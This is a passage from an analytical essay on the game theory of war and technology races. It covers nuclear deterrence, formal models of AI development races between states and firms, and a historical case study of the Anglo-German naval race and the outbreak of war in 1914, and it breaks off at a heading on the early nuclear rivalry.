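Peace is less safe in the second row than in the first, even though every kind of war is worse. The added weapons make attacking a little less tempting, but they make being struck first far worse. In the third row, striking first hardly helps. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this is how nuclear weapons could have kept the superpowers from fighting while semi-automatic weapons made African civil wars worse. If both sides knew the payoffs and knew that the other knew them, more weapons would always help keep the peace, because only the temptation to attack a peaceful rival would matter.

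*The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) also finds that making war more damaging can make it more or less likely. In its model, each side's aggression makes the other more aggressive when war does little damage and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression makes the other side more inclined to back down. Nobody can measure these payoffs for real governments, so neither model can show which weapons fall in the dangerous middle range.

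Inequality can also make peace safer in the model of Chassang and Padro i Miquel. Peace holds if the product of what the two states would each lose by attacking a peaceful rival is greater than the product of what each would gain by striking back at once instead of waiting. In the first game, 2 × 2 is less than 3 × 3, so peace fails. If one state becomes much stronger, it might get 9 from striking first, 8 if both strike, and 7.5 from suffering the first blow, while the weaker state gets 2, 1 and 0.5. Then 1 × 8 is far greater than 0.5 × 0.5, so peace holds. The stronger state is more tempted to attack than before, but neither state loses much by letting the other move first. This only works while the weaker state can still make war worse than peace for the stronger one, which would attack if striking first were worth more than the 10 it gets from peace.

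### Small wars under a nuclear stalemate

Secure retaliation may make general war so unlikely that smaller attacks look safe. Strategists call this the *stability-instability paradox*. Suppose that in the game with secure retaliation, a state could seize an island and raise its payoff from 10 to 11, but with some chance of starting a general war that would reduce its payoff to 2. Seizing the island raises its expected payoff if that chance is below one in nine. If the chance is 20 per cent when both sides have vulnerable forces and 5 per cent when both have secure ones, the island is worth seizing only when both sides' forces are secure.

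The idea usually goes back to a 1965 essay by the political scientist Glenn Snyder, but Snyder added that "one could argue precisely the opposite" (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). One reason, from Schelling, is that even a limited war can get out of hand through false alarms, panic or misunderstanding, so an attacker has to reckon with a risk that neither government fully controls. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* builds this risk into a formal model in which ordinary troops affect both who would win a limited war and how likely it is to turn nuclear.

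Evidence for the paradox is mixed. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought at Kargil in 1999. Trager (2024) recalls in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* that Kapur and Ganguly disagreed over whether the tests prompted such fighting or failed to prevent it. Rauchhaus (2009) found in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* that war was much less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, and took his results as support for the paradox. But a 2015 study by Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, quoted in E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox*, found that pairs of nuclear states were neither more nor less likely than other pairs to fight wars or smaller conflicts. The paradox is probably best treated as a possibility between nuclear powers rather than a rule.

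### What a second strike would mean for an AI project

A missile that survives an attack can be used to punish the attacker, but an AI project's survival does not in itself punish anyone. Backups and spare data centres can still help to prevent an attack by reducing what the attacker gains. In the first game, suppose they cut the value of striking first from 8 to 6 and raise the value of suffering the first blow from 0 to 2. Waiting is then the best choice until the chance of attack reaches 80 per cent, rather than 40 per cent, even though neither side has gained any new means of retaliation.

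How much stored copies and multiple data centres protect a project depends on what the attacker wants. A stored copy of a model would survive the loss of the data centre that trained it, although its owner would still need chips to run it. If a project used ten equal data centres and an attack on each had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, two would survive on average, and the chance of losing all ten would be about 11 per cent. Those odds might discourage a rival who needed to end the project for good, but a rival who only wanted to catch up could succeed with much less damage. For example, if sabotage set back a developer with a four-month lead by six months, the developer would keep its project but fall two months behind.

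Some of Wohlstetter's hurdles apply here. Every additional copy of a model is another that could be stolen, and spare data centres cost money in peacetime. A government also can't decide to retaliate until it knows an attack took place and who was behind it. A missile strike would leave little doubt, but sabotage might look like faulty equipment.

A state that lost its best data centres could still retaliate without AI, by hacking, bombing or imposing sanctions, and it would keep any secure nuclear forces it had. But a threat to answer a wrecked data centre with nuclear weapons would be hard to believe, and sabotage is the sort of smaller attack to which the stability-instability paradox applies. A threat to wreck the attacker's data centres in return would be more believable. That threat works best between near-peers, because a state far behind in AI has little AI capacity to lose.

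Protecting a project could also frighten the other side. Nuclear deterrence relies on exposed cities and protected weapons, but a data centre could resemble both, since it is valuable enough to hold hostage and might produce the means to disarm a rival. If each government relied on its ability to sabotage the other's project, as in MAIM, backups and bunkers would look like preparation for a bid for dominance, even if the owner only wanted to be safe. Inspections might calm that fear, but Schelling noted that inspectors who keep track of an enemy's missiles also learn where to aim. A list of data centres would help a saboteur in the same way.

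## Formal models of races for a decisive technology

The bargaining model mostly takes shifts in power between two states as given, but rivals in a technology race cause these shifts by deciding how much effort to invest and how much danger to accept. Economists first studied such decisions among firms competing for a patent, and later writers adapted their methods to AI.

### Races between firms

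Suppose two firms compete for a patent worth 100. Each must spend 30 on research to finish, neither can work faster than the other, and the loser gets nothing. If they are level, each has an even chance of winning and expects a profit of 50 - 30 = 20, so both race. But if one firm is a week ahead and cannot be overtaken, the other would lose 30 by racing, so it drops out and the leader can finish without hurrying.

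Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole analysed such races in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983). They found that even a tiny lead can make the follower quit if the lead is secure, but that the race continues if the follower might leapfrog the leader, for example by speeding up before the leader notices. In their example, the follower keeps racing as long as its chance of finishing first is above 30 per cent. Economists use *preemption* in these models to mean a firm moving early enough to make its rivals give up, not an attack on them.

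Christopher Harris and John Vickers added luck in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their model the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. One reason is that extra effort improves a firm's chance of winning most when the outcome is most uncertain. The same extra effort might raise a firm's chance from 50 to 55 per cent in an even race, but a strong leader's only from 90 to 92, or a distant follower's from 10 to 12.

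A secure lead can end a patent race between firms because the losing firm can drop out and make something else. Between states, such a lead might start a war, since a state that learns it is losing may attack instead, as in the bargaining model.

The outcome also depends heavily on the loser getting nothing. If finishing second were worth 40, the follower would stay in the race, because 40 is more than the 30 it must spend. But winning would then be worth only 60 more than losing, so both firms would have less reason to hurry.

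### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI developers who can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 - *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

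If two such enemies know each other's capabilities, the size of the lead limits how safe the leader can be and still win. A leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level it would lose to a follower who took no precautions. Equally capable teams take no precautions, and disaster is certain. A leader who is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

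| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

With two teams, the danger is greater when each knows the other's capability. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so a team that cuts corners wins only if both are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams also cut corners if their capabilities are close. More competitors usually increase the danger as well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting up an industry shifts its resources towards speed.

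Lower enmity makes disaster less likely on average, but it does not help teams that are exactly level. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, so a lead of zero gives zero safety. Halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 only reduces the lead needed for complete safety from 1 to 0.5.

That bleak result for equals comes from assuming that the slightest edge always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption by adding a number, *m*, for how decisive the race is. A team that is 0.1 ahead after subtracting each team's safety level wins about 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6, and 99 per cent if it is 50.

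In the model, two states that know they are level choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1. With enmity (*e*) at 1, they are completely safe when *m* is 2, even though the loser gets nothing. When *m* is 6, their safety level is a third, so the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. Halving the enmity would cut that to 33 per cent. "Winner-takes-all" can mean either that the loser gets nothing or that the smallest lead decides the race. Evenly matched states become reckless only when both are close to true.

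A gap between the states makes the race safer. If *m* is 6, enmity is 1 and one state is ahead by 1, the leader takes nearly full precautions and the chance of disaster falls from 67 to about 19 per cent. Finding out a rival's position can therefore lead both states to take more precautions if they are far apart, or fewer if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the danger from learning they are close outweighs the benefit from learning they are far apart only in very decisive races. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy when *m* is above 6 and less dangerous when it is below 6.

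They illustrate this with historical cases. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then hurried and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race, because its rivals did not know how far it had got. These cases fit the model, but there is only one for each combination of gap and secrecy. They also show only whether governments hurried, not how much care they took.

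Not all such models make equality the most dangerous position. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states decide whether to use a technology before they have learned to make it safer. If the rivals are moderately hostile, the laggard does not use the risky technology until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the same model, a wider gap makes disaster more likely when hostility is high.

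### From racing to sabotage

Governments must also decide whether to race at all. The RAND Corporation report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes a game between two equal countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of finishing first.

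Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. If both countries develop normally, each expects 60. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, which adds 0.3 × 80 = 24 to its expected payoff. If the danger subtracts 10, it expects 74. If both accelerate, each expects 50. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, because each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither did.

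If the danger lowers payoffs by 30, accelerating alone yields only 54, so a country that trusts its rival to develop normally will do the same. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 30 by accelerating too and only 6 by developing normally. It is now stable for both countries to develop normally or for both to accelerate, and which happens depends on trust. In general, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 - *x*)(*A* - *B*) > *c*, and otherwise a problem of trust.

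The dilemma depends on a large difference between winning and losing. With *c* at 10, it disappears once the loser's payoff exceeds about 67. Racing out of distrust is harder to eliminate, because it remains stable as long as winning is even slightly better than losing. Once one country accelerates, both face the danger, and the other cannot reduce it by holding back.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches similar conclusions for states that may be unequal, assuming that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Nearly equal states are the most likely to be stuck in a race, unless they think that losing control of AI would be very harmful. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier. In the model, a clear leader may also pause because it fears catastrophe, while the laggard races on in the hope of overtaking it.

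Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose the danger is a loss of 10, both speeds of development earn the same before then, and the countries agree that if one accelerates, both will do so from then on. A country that breaks the agreement gains 24 if AGI arrives in that round, but it loses 10 whenever AGI arrives. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above about 42 per cent, so the agreement holds while AGI looks remote and may collapse when it looks close. Secrecy can also undermine the agreement. If the chance is 10 per cent a round, a country benefits from cheating if it can hide it for six rounds.

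In the models so far, the rivals can only speed up or slow down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) lets the United States and China sabotage each other. Its first game is another prisoner's dilemma, played once. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country gains from sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. This result holds without a decisive prize, as long as sabotage still benefits a country after allowing for the other side's sabotage.

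Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds, and preemptive strikes, which here are real attacks. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The effect of repetition is surprising, because the prospect of later punishment usually helps rivals to cooperate, as it does in Abraham and colleagues' model. Perhaps a country about to acquire a decisive weapon has little to fear from later rounds because the winner takes all in Root's games. If so, repetition might help again if the loser could still retaliate. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last version, which adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of AGI to other countries. The two rivals then have a common interest in keeping AGI from spreading.

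### The missing brake

Fear of disaster restrains nuclear powers, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that it does not restrain countries racing towards a dangerous AGI.

Tan starts with a state that is considering a nuclear first strike. With probability *q* the strike disarms the rival and wins a prize. If it fails, the rival retaliates and does damage *D*. The strike costs *I* either way, and waiting is worth 0 because both countries survive. The state strikes only if the prize is worth more than this threshold:

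threshold = (*I* + (1 - *q*)*D*)/*q*

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the threshold is about 12 if the strike has a 90 per cent chance of disarming the rival, and 910 if the chance is 10 per cent. Secure retaliatory forces, which keep *q* low, and more destructive weapons, which raise *D*, both make a first strike less attractive.

In the AGI race, *q* is the chance that AGI is safe, and *D* is what each country loses in a catastrophe that strikes them both. Tan assumes that if one country holds back, the other deploys AGI with the same chance of catastrophe. The expected damage is then the same whether a country deploys or waits, so it cancels out and the threshold falls to *I*/*q*. If AGI has only a 10 per cent chance of being safe and the prize is worth 20, deploying it is worth -89 and letting the rival deploy it is worth -90. Each country would therefore rather deploy, even though a catastrophe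 is likely. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

Winner-takes-all makes this race more intense, but the damage *D* cancels even without it. If the loser receives a share *S* of the prize, the threshold becomes *I*/((1 - 2*S*)*q*). With *q* at 0.9, giving the loser a quarter of the prize raises the threshold only from 1.1 to 2.2, and raising it to 11 takes a share of about 45 per cent. With an equal split, no prize is large enough to make a country rush.

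What removes the brake is the assumption that the rival is certain to deploy. If holding back gives some chance that nobody will deploy, part of the damage stays in the calculation. For the same costs, and with the winner taking everything, the thresholds are:

| Chance that the rival deploys if a country holds back | Threshold if AGI has a 90% chance of being safe | Threshold if AGI has a 10% chance of being safe |
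|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 10 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 100 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 460 |
| 0% | 12 | 910 |

The last row is identical to the nuclear case. Even a one in ten chance that the rival would also hold back raises the threshold for a very dangerous AGI tenfold. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so a country should expect its rival to keep accelerating. That may fit two governments that cannot monitor each other, but it rules out the restraint that the model is supposed to test.

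Tan also assumes that AGI would leave the loser unable to retaliate, which Fearon doubts. A threat of retaliation would discourage deployment because only the country that deployed AGI would suffer it. If deploying AGI with a 90 per cent chance of being safe brought retaliation with a harm of 50, the threshold would rise from 1.1 to about 57.

A country that trusts itself more than its rival may hurry because it fears a catastrophe. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 85 per cent chance. With *D* at 100, being first reduces its expected loss by 5, which is more than the cost of 1, so it would deploy even if the prize were worthless. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it wants to be first. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster would do little to slow the race, and might speed it up, unless governments respond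 by changing what the winner gains or what a careless developer has to pay.

The danger of disaster does restrain rivals who can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Both firms earn profits until a disaster occurs, even if one falls behind. Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by 5 per cent if neither gets ahead of safety research. If racing adds a constant disaster risk of more than 5 per cent a year, both are better off at the slower pace.

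When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels they may race or restrain themselves, and at high levels only restraint is stable. Under restraint, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while a leader waits if it has gone far enough beyond what is safe. Both slow down once they are level and no further ahead than safety research allows, so the race can stop at parity. Restraint is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can then build a lead before the other responds.

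In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race ends at a definite point. If the news arrives too slowly, both may race until disaster. Faster detection isn't always better, because when the firms trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh think their models of firms may also apply to the United States and China.

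Tan expects monitoring to work less well when the race has a finish line. While both countries are far from AGI, inspectors can reassure each that the other is not about to deploy it. But if they report that one country has nearly finished, the other may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Monitoring is therefore more likely to calm rivals if coming second is tolerable.

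## The naval race before 1914 and the outbreak of war

From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet to challenge Britain, which had the world's largest navy, and Britain spent heavily to stay ahead. Germany never reached parity at sea and had largely given up the contest by 1914. The two countries went to war that August, but the German leaders who risked war in July worried more about the Russian army than about the British navy. These facts weaken the naval race as an example of an arms race that led to war, though people often cite it as the standard case.

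### A ship that devalued older fleets

Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in February 1906. It carried ten heavy guns instead of the usual four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship. *Jane's Fighting Ships*, an annual guide to the world's navies, rated it equal to two or three ordinary battleships. Similar ships soon became known as dreadnoughts.

Britain had the most old battleships, so it lost the most when the dreadnought made them obsolete. Suppose Britain has 60 old battleships and Germany has 20, a three-to-one lead. If each country then builds ten dreadnoughts, each worth three older ships, Britain's strength is 90 and Germany's is 50, so the lead falls to less than two to one. If the older ships are instead useless against dreadnoughts, the two navies are level. Britain could not have avoided this by waiting, because the United States and Japan were already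 planning similar ships. Building first at least gave it a head start of about two years on Germany.

The yearly figures in History Learning's *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914* seem to count battleships at their launch:

| Year | British dreadnoughts added | German dreadnoughts added | British total | German total | German total as a share of British |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
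| 1907 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 1909 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| 1911 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| 1912 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| 1913–14 | 10 | 4 | 29 | 17 | 59% |

Germany was further behind Britain in 1909 than the table shows. The figures seem to leave out battlecruisers, which had similar guns to battleships but less armour and more speed. With battlecruisers included, Britain had launched about 12 ships by the end of that year and Germany 8.

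### The risk fleet and the danger zone

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's Imperial Naval Office, did not think Germany needed parity. In February 1900 his staff drafted a memo, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The "Risk Fleet"*, which proposed raising the German battle fleet from one-third to two-thirds of British strength. Britain had little army to defend it if it lost its home fleet, so it would hesitate to risk that fleet in battle. The staff expected that Britain would be unable to build as fast as Germany, because it had so many old ships to replace, and that it would struggle to find crews.

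Tirpitz also counted on Britain's other rivals. Suppose Britain has 30 battleships, France has 15, and Britain loses one ship for every German ship it sinks. If Germany has 10 ships, Britain can destroy them all and still have 20, more than France. If Germany has 20, Britain can still win but will have only 10 left, fewer than France. A German fleet too weak to win could therefore still deter Britain from attacking.

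The plan was most dangerous while the fleet was half built. In the example, a German fleet of 10 ships is too small to deter an attack, but if Britain expects it to reach 20, Britain has a reason to attack soon. German leaders called this period the *danger zone* and tried to get through it without alarming Britain. Tirpitz assured Emperor Wilhelm II that his 1908 naval bill looked "as small and harmless as possible".

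The other rivals did not stay hostile. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and Japan destroyed much of the Russian fleet in 1905. Once France is friendly, Britain in the example can safely end a war with 10 ships left. The German programme encouraged this reconciliation. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a debate among four scholars, the historian Marc Trachtenberg writes that a naval challenge was bound to push Britain towards France and Russia, and that the Germans should have foreseen this.

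Many Germans feared that Britain would strike first. In 1807 the British had attacked Copenhagen, although Denmark was neutral, and seized the Danish fleet to keep it from Napoleon. Jonathan Steinberg's 1966 article "The Copenhagen Complex" is about the German fear of a similar attack. In December 1904 rumours of a British attack became so strong that the German ambassador to London had to reassure Wilhelm that none was coming.

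Germany's fear of a British first strike had some basis. Admiral John Fisher, who became professional head of the Royal Navy in 1904, recalled in *Memories* (1919) that he had suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should "Copenhagen" the German fleet. The King reportedly replied that Fisher must be mad, and no British government adopted the idea. Yet German planners came to treat an early British attack as certain. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Tirpitz argued around 1909 that the Admiralty and the British government would feel driven to seek battle near the German coast as soon as possible. In 1914 Britain instead relied mainly on a distant blockade.

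### The scare of 1909 and the failure to agree

Germany's 1906 naval law provided for three large ships a year, and the 1908 law raised this to four a year for the next four years. Britain paid limited attention to the German programme at first. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), British building until after 1906 had more to do with France, Russia and limits on spending than with Germany. In December 1907 the Admiralty proposed slowing construction.

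Britain's naval attaché in Berlin warned in the autumn of 1908 that the Germans had an extra battleship under construction. A shipyard in Danzig had in fact asked for an early contract for a ship due in 1909, to avoid laying off workers. Many in Britain concluded that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding. The Admiralty asked for six new ships, the Conservative opposition wanted eight, and the Cabinet agreed to start four at once and four more by spring 1910 if they proved necessary. Britain built all eight.

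Germans feared a surprise attack, while the British feared that Germany would secretly overtake them. Britain eased its fear by building more ships instead of attacking, although this made Germany's position worse. The scare therefore led to an expensive shipbuilding programme rather than the spiral towards a first strike that Schelling described.

Attempts to limit the race failed. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin for talks. Germany was willing to accept British naval superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war in which Germany was not the aggressor. But Britain already had superiority and expected to keep it, so Germany was offering it nothing new. A promise of neutrality might also have helped Germany to defeat France, after which Germany could have spent far more on ships. Tirpitz could also block any agreement that cut his programme,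 and according to 1914-1918-online, the talks never had a chance.

### Why Britain did not strike

Britain had the chance to attack the German fleet while it was still weak, as Tirpitz feared, but building more ships was a cheaper way to keep its odds in a war from worsening. The Liberal government showed that it would raise taxes to pay for them. By 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction, against Germany's 26. This lead of 73 per cent exceeded the Admiralty's target of 60 per cent.

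An attack would also have achieved less than the one on Copenhagen had. Sinking the German fleet would have left the German army able to march into France. Since no British government came close to ordering an attack, historians cannot tell from the records which consideration would have mattered most if Germany had started to win the race.

Germany could not keep up because its national debt doubled between 1900 and 1908, new taxes met strong resistance in parliament, and it was also paying for Europe's largest army. From 1912 Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg and army leaders pushed spending back towards the army, and the naval race eased. 1914-1918-online concludes that the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914. However, it left both countries more hostile and less able to compromise. Losing the race also added to German leaders' fear that their country was falling behind,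 which made them more willing to take risks in July 1914.

### Germany's window on land

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. It planned to send most of its army against France first, while Russia slowly assembled its troops, and then turn east. The plan might work if Germany needed six weeks to defeat France and Russia needed six weeks to attack in strength, but if better railways allowed Russia to attack after three weeks, Germany would face two full-scale wars at once. Russia was enlarging its army and building such railways, partly with French loans, and expected to finish by about 1917.

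The best-known evidence that German leaders wanted to fight before then comes from a meeting on 8 December 1912, during the First Balkan War. Haldane had just warned the German ambassador that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. Wilhelm summoned his senior naval officers and the army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke. Admiral Georg von Müller's diary, translated in *The "War Council" (December 1912)* (German History in Documents and Images), records that Moltke thought war inevitable and said "the sooner, the better". Tirpitz preferred to wait a year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would get worse because Germany's opponents were arming faster.

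Tirpitz wanted the delay partly because Germany was still widening the Kiel Canal so that dreadnoughts could use it to move between the Baltic and the North Sea. According to Michael Clemmesen, Fisher and some German leaders thought Germany would be readier to risk war after the canal reopened in summer 1914. Germany would therefore be best placed to fight between that summer and about 1917.

But Müller wrote that the meeting had "almost no results". He noted that Moltke wanted war soon but had not proposed an ultimatum that would start one. The chancellor did not attend and heard about the meeting days later. The diary is good evidence of what Moltke thought but much weaker evidence of a plan for war.

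Moltke had not changed his mind by 1914. According to Mental Floss, he told the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, in May that Germany had no alternative to a preventive war while it could still more or less match its enemies. Bethmann shared at least part of this fear. In early July his secretary, Kurt Riezler, recorded him saying that the future belonged to Russia, "which grows and grows". After the war began, Bethmann admitted that it had been preventive "in a certain sense", because the generals had said that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

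On the eve of war, Germany spent about 3.5 per cent of its national income on its armed forces. The historian Niall Ferguson, whom Trachtenberg cites, thinks it could have afforded more. If so, its military prospects were worsening largely because its politicians could not agree on who should pay for higher spending.

### Did Germany want the war?

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, although Russia might defend the Serbs and France was Russia's ally. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders had decided in December 1912 to fight, and used the assassination to start a war for mastery of Europe.

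Few historians still accept all of this. Trachtenberg checked Fischer's footnotes and found serious errors. For example, Fischer wrote that after the 1912 meeting Bethmann wanted to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war, and cited a memorandum by Bethmann as proof. In that memorandum, Bethmann told the service chiefs that the public must learn nothing of their preparations and that he would not tolerate press agitation. By 1988 even Fischer denied ever claiming that Germany planned the war long in advance. Stephen Schuker, replying to Trachtenberg in the same debate, thinks these criticisms are exaggerated and finds most of Fischer's readings convincing.

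Dale Copeland drops Fischer's argument that German leaders wanted to escape trouble at home, but goes further on July 1914. In his view they preferred a continental war to any peaceful outcome, because they expected Russia to overtake them. Trachtenberg thinks they wanted Austria-Hungary to defeat Serbia and accepted the risk of a larger war. Copeland sets out the two views as rankings of what Germany wanted:

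| Germany's preference | Copeland's view | Trachtenberg's view, according to Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Continental war with Austria-Hungary's support | Local war against Serbia |
| Second | Local war against Serbia | Negotiated settlement |
| Third | Negotiated settlement | Existing peace |
| Fourth | Existing peace | Continental war with Austria-Hungary's support |
| Worst | Continental war without that support | Continental war without that support |

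Trachtenberg's and Copeland's accounts differ on whether concessions could have satisfied Germany. If Trachtenberg is right, Russia could have given Germany the outcome it most wanted by letting Austria-Hungary defeat Serbia, but if Copeland is right, even that would have disappointed German leaders.

Copeland relies heavily on two changes in German behaviour. Germany held Austria-Hungary back during the Balkan crisis of 1912–13 but urged it on in July 1914. During the earlier crisis, Bethmann wrote that forcing a solution would be a mistake while better conditions might be coming. Then on 1 August 1914 Germany suddenly declared war on Russia, although it did not expect to fight there for weeks and talks were still possible. Copeland thinks the aim was to stop Russia and Austria-Hungary from settling. He also quotes Moltke, who heard that day that Britain might keep France out of the war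 and complained that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

Other evidence counts against Copeland's case. In early July the Kaiser, Bethmann and the army leaders seem to have agreed that Russia would probably stay out if Austria-Hungary acted quickly. On 18 July Jagow still hoped to keep the war local. On 30 July Bethmann told Prussian ministers that governments had lost control and "the stone had started rolling". Germany may also have treated 1914 differently from 1913 because the assassination had made its only reliable ally look weaker. Copeland's case is therefore fairly strong for Moltke but weaker for Bethmann. Trachtenberg himself accepts that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders readier to risk war, although the historians Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte deny that Bethmann thought in terms of preventive war.

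Schuker objects that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed, so they acted against a hypothetical danger. Robert Jervis, introducing the debate, finds their fear reasonable. Whether Russia would have attacked matters less in the bargaining model, because a stronger Russia could also have extracted concessions in the Balkans without attacking.

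### Allies, timetables and mistakes

Some French leaders also thought it better to fight soon. General Edouard de Castelnau, the second-highest officer in the French army, wrote on 30 July that France would never find a better strategic occasion. Trachtenberg takes such remarks as a sign that Germany was not the only power thinking in terms of preventive war. Copeland replies that France and Russia had every reason to wait until Russia finished rearming, and preferred immediate war only because they believed that Germany had made war unavoidable. If he is right, Germany's fear of losing its chance to win made war seem urgent to rivals who would have gained from delay.

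Alliances also affected the timing. France could count on Russian help in a war that began over Serbia, but perhaps not in one over a purely Franco-German quarrel. Bethmann thought that Germany could win if it went to war for Austria-Hungary, but feared that Austria-Hungary might not go to war for Germany. The same crisis therefore looked favourable to both sides.

A. J. P. Taylor blamed mobilisation plans and called the result "war by timetable". Germany's plan would fail if it waited while Russia assembled its army, so Russian general mobilisation meant war almost automatically. Germany learned of that mobilisation on 31 July, gave Russia twelve hours to reverse it, and declared war the next day. The plan put pressure on Germany to move first, on top of any wish to fight before 1917. But Trachtenberg and Copeland agree that the timetables did not trap the politicians. Bethmann knew the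 risk, because he had said a week earlier that Germany would have to strike at once if Russia mobilised.

Misjudgement is harder to rule out. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) describes leaders who acted on one-sided stories about themselves and their rivals. Moltke did not expect an easy victory, and wrote in late July that the war would destroy the civilisation of almost all Europe for decades. He nevertheless pressed Bethmann to mobilise (Moltke 1914, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*). In the bargaining model, even a declining state avoids war if it expects large enough losses from fighting. Either Moltke thought later defeat would be worse still, or he was not weighing those losses as the model assumes.

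### What the case supports

The naval race mattered less to the outbreak of war than the shifting balance of power on land, which was harder to measure. Journalists could compare battleship numbers every year, and when Britain fell behind its own targets, it ordered more ships. Germany saw no comparable remedy on land. It expected its position to worsen within about three years, had few possible allies and did not raise enough money to keep up. Observers who watched only the naval figures would have seen tension easing after 1912, just as the danger on land grew.

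But fear of decline does not explain why the war came in 1914. Germany would have had better odds in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and faced a revolution at home, yet it did not attack. An assassination, an alliance and a war plan that left little time for talks helped to turn the fear into war. After more than a century of study, historians still disagree about what Bethmann wanted in the July crisis, so the crisis cannot show how often a state in Germany's position would choose to fight.

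## The nuclear rivalry from American monopoly to parity

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it stayed far ahead of the Soviet Union until the mid-1960s. American officials expected to lose this lead. In the bargaining model, that expectation is a strong reason to attack while the lead lasts. Some of them proposed attacking, and later governments considered striking China's nuclear programme, but none of these attacks took place.

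### A lead that would not last

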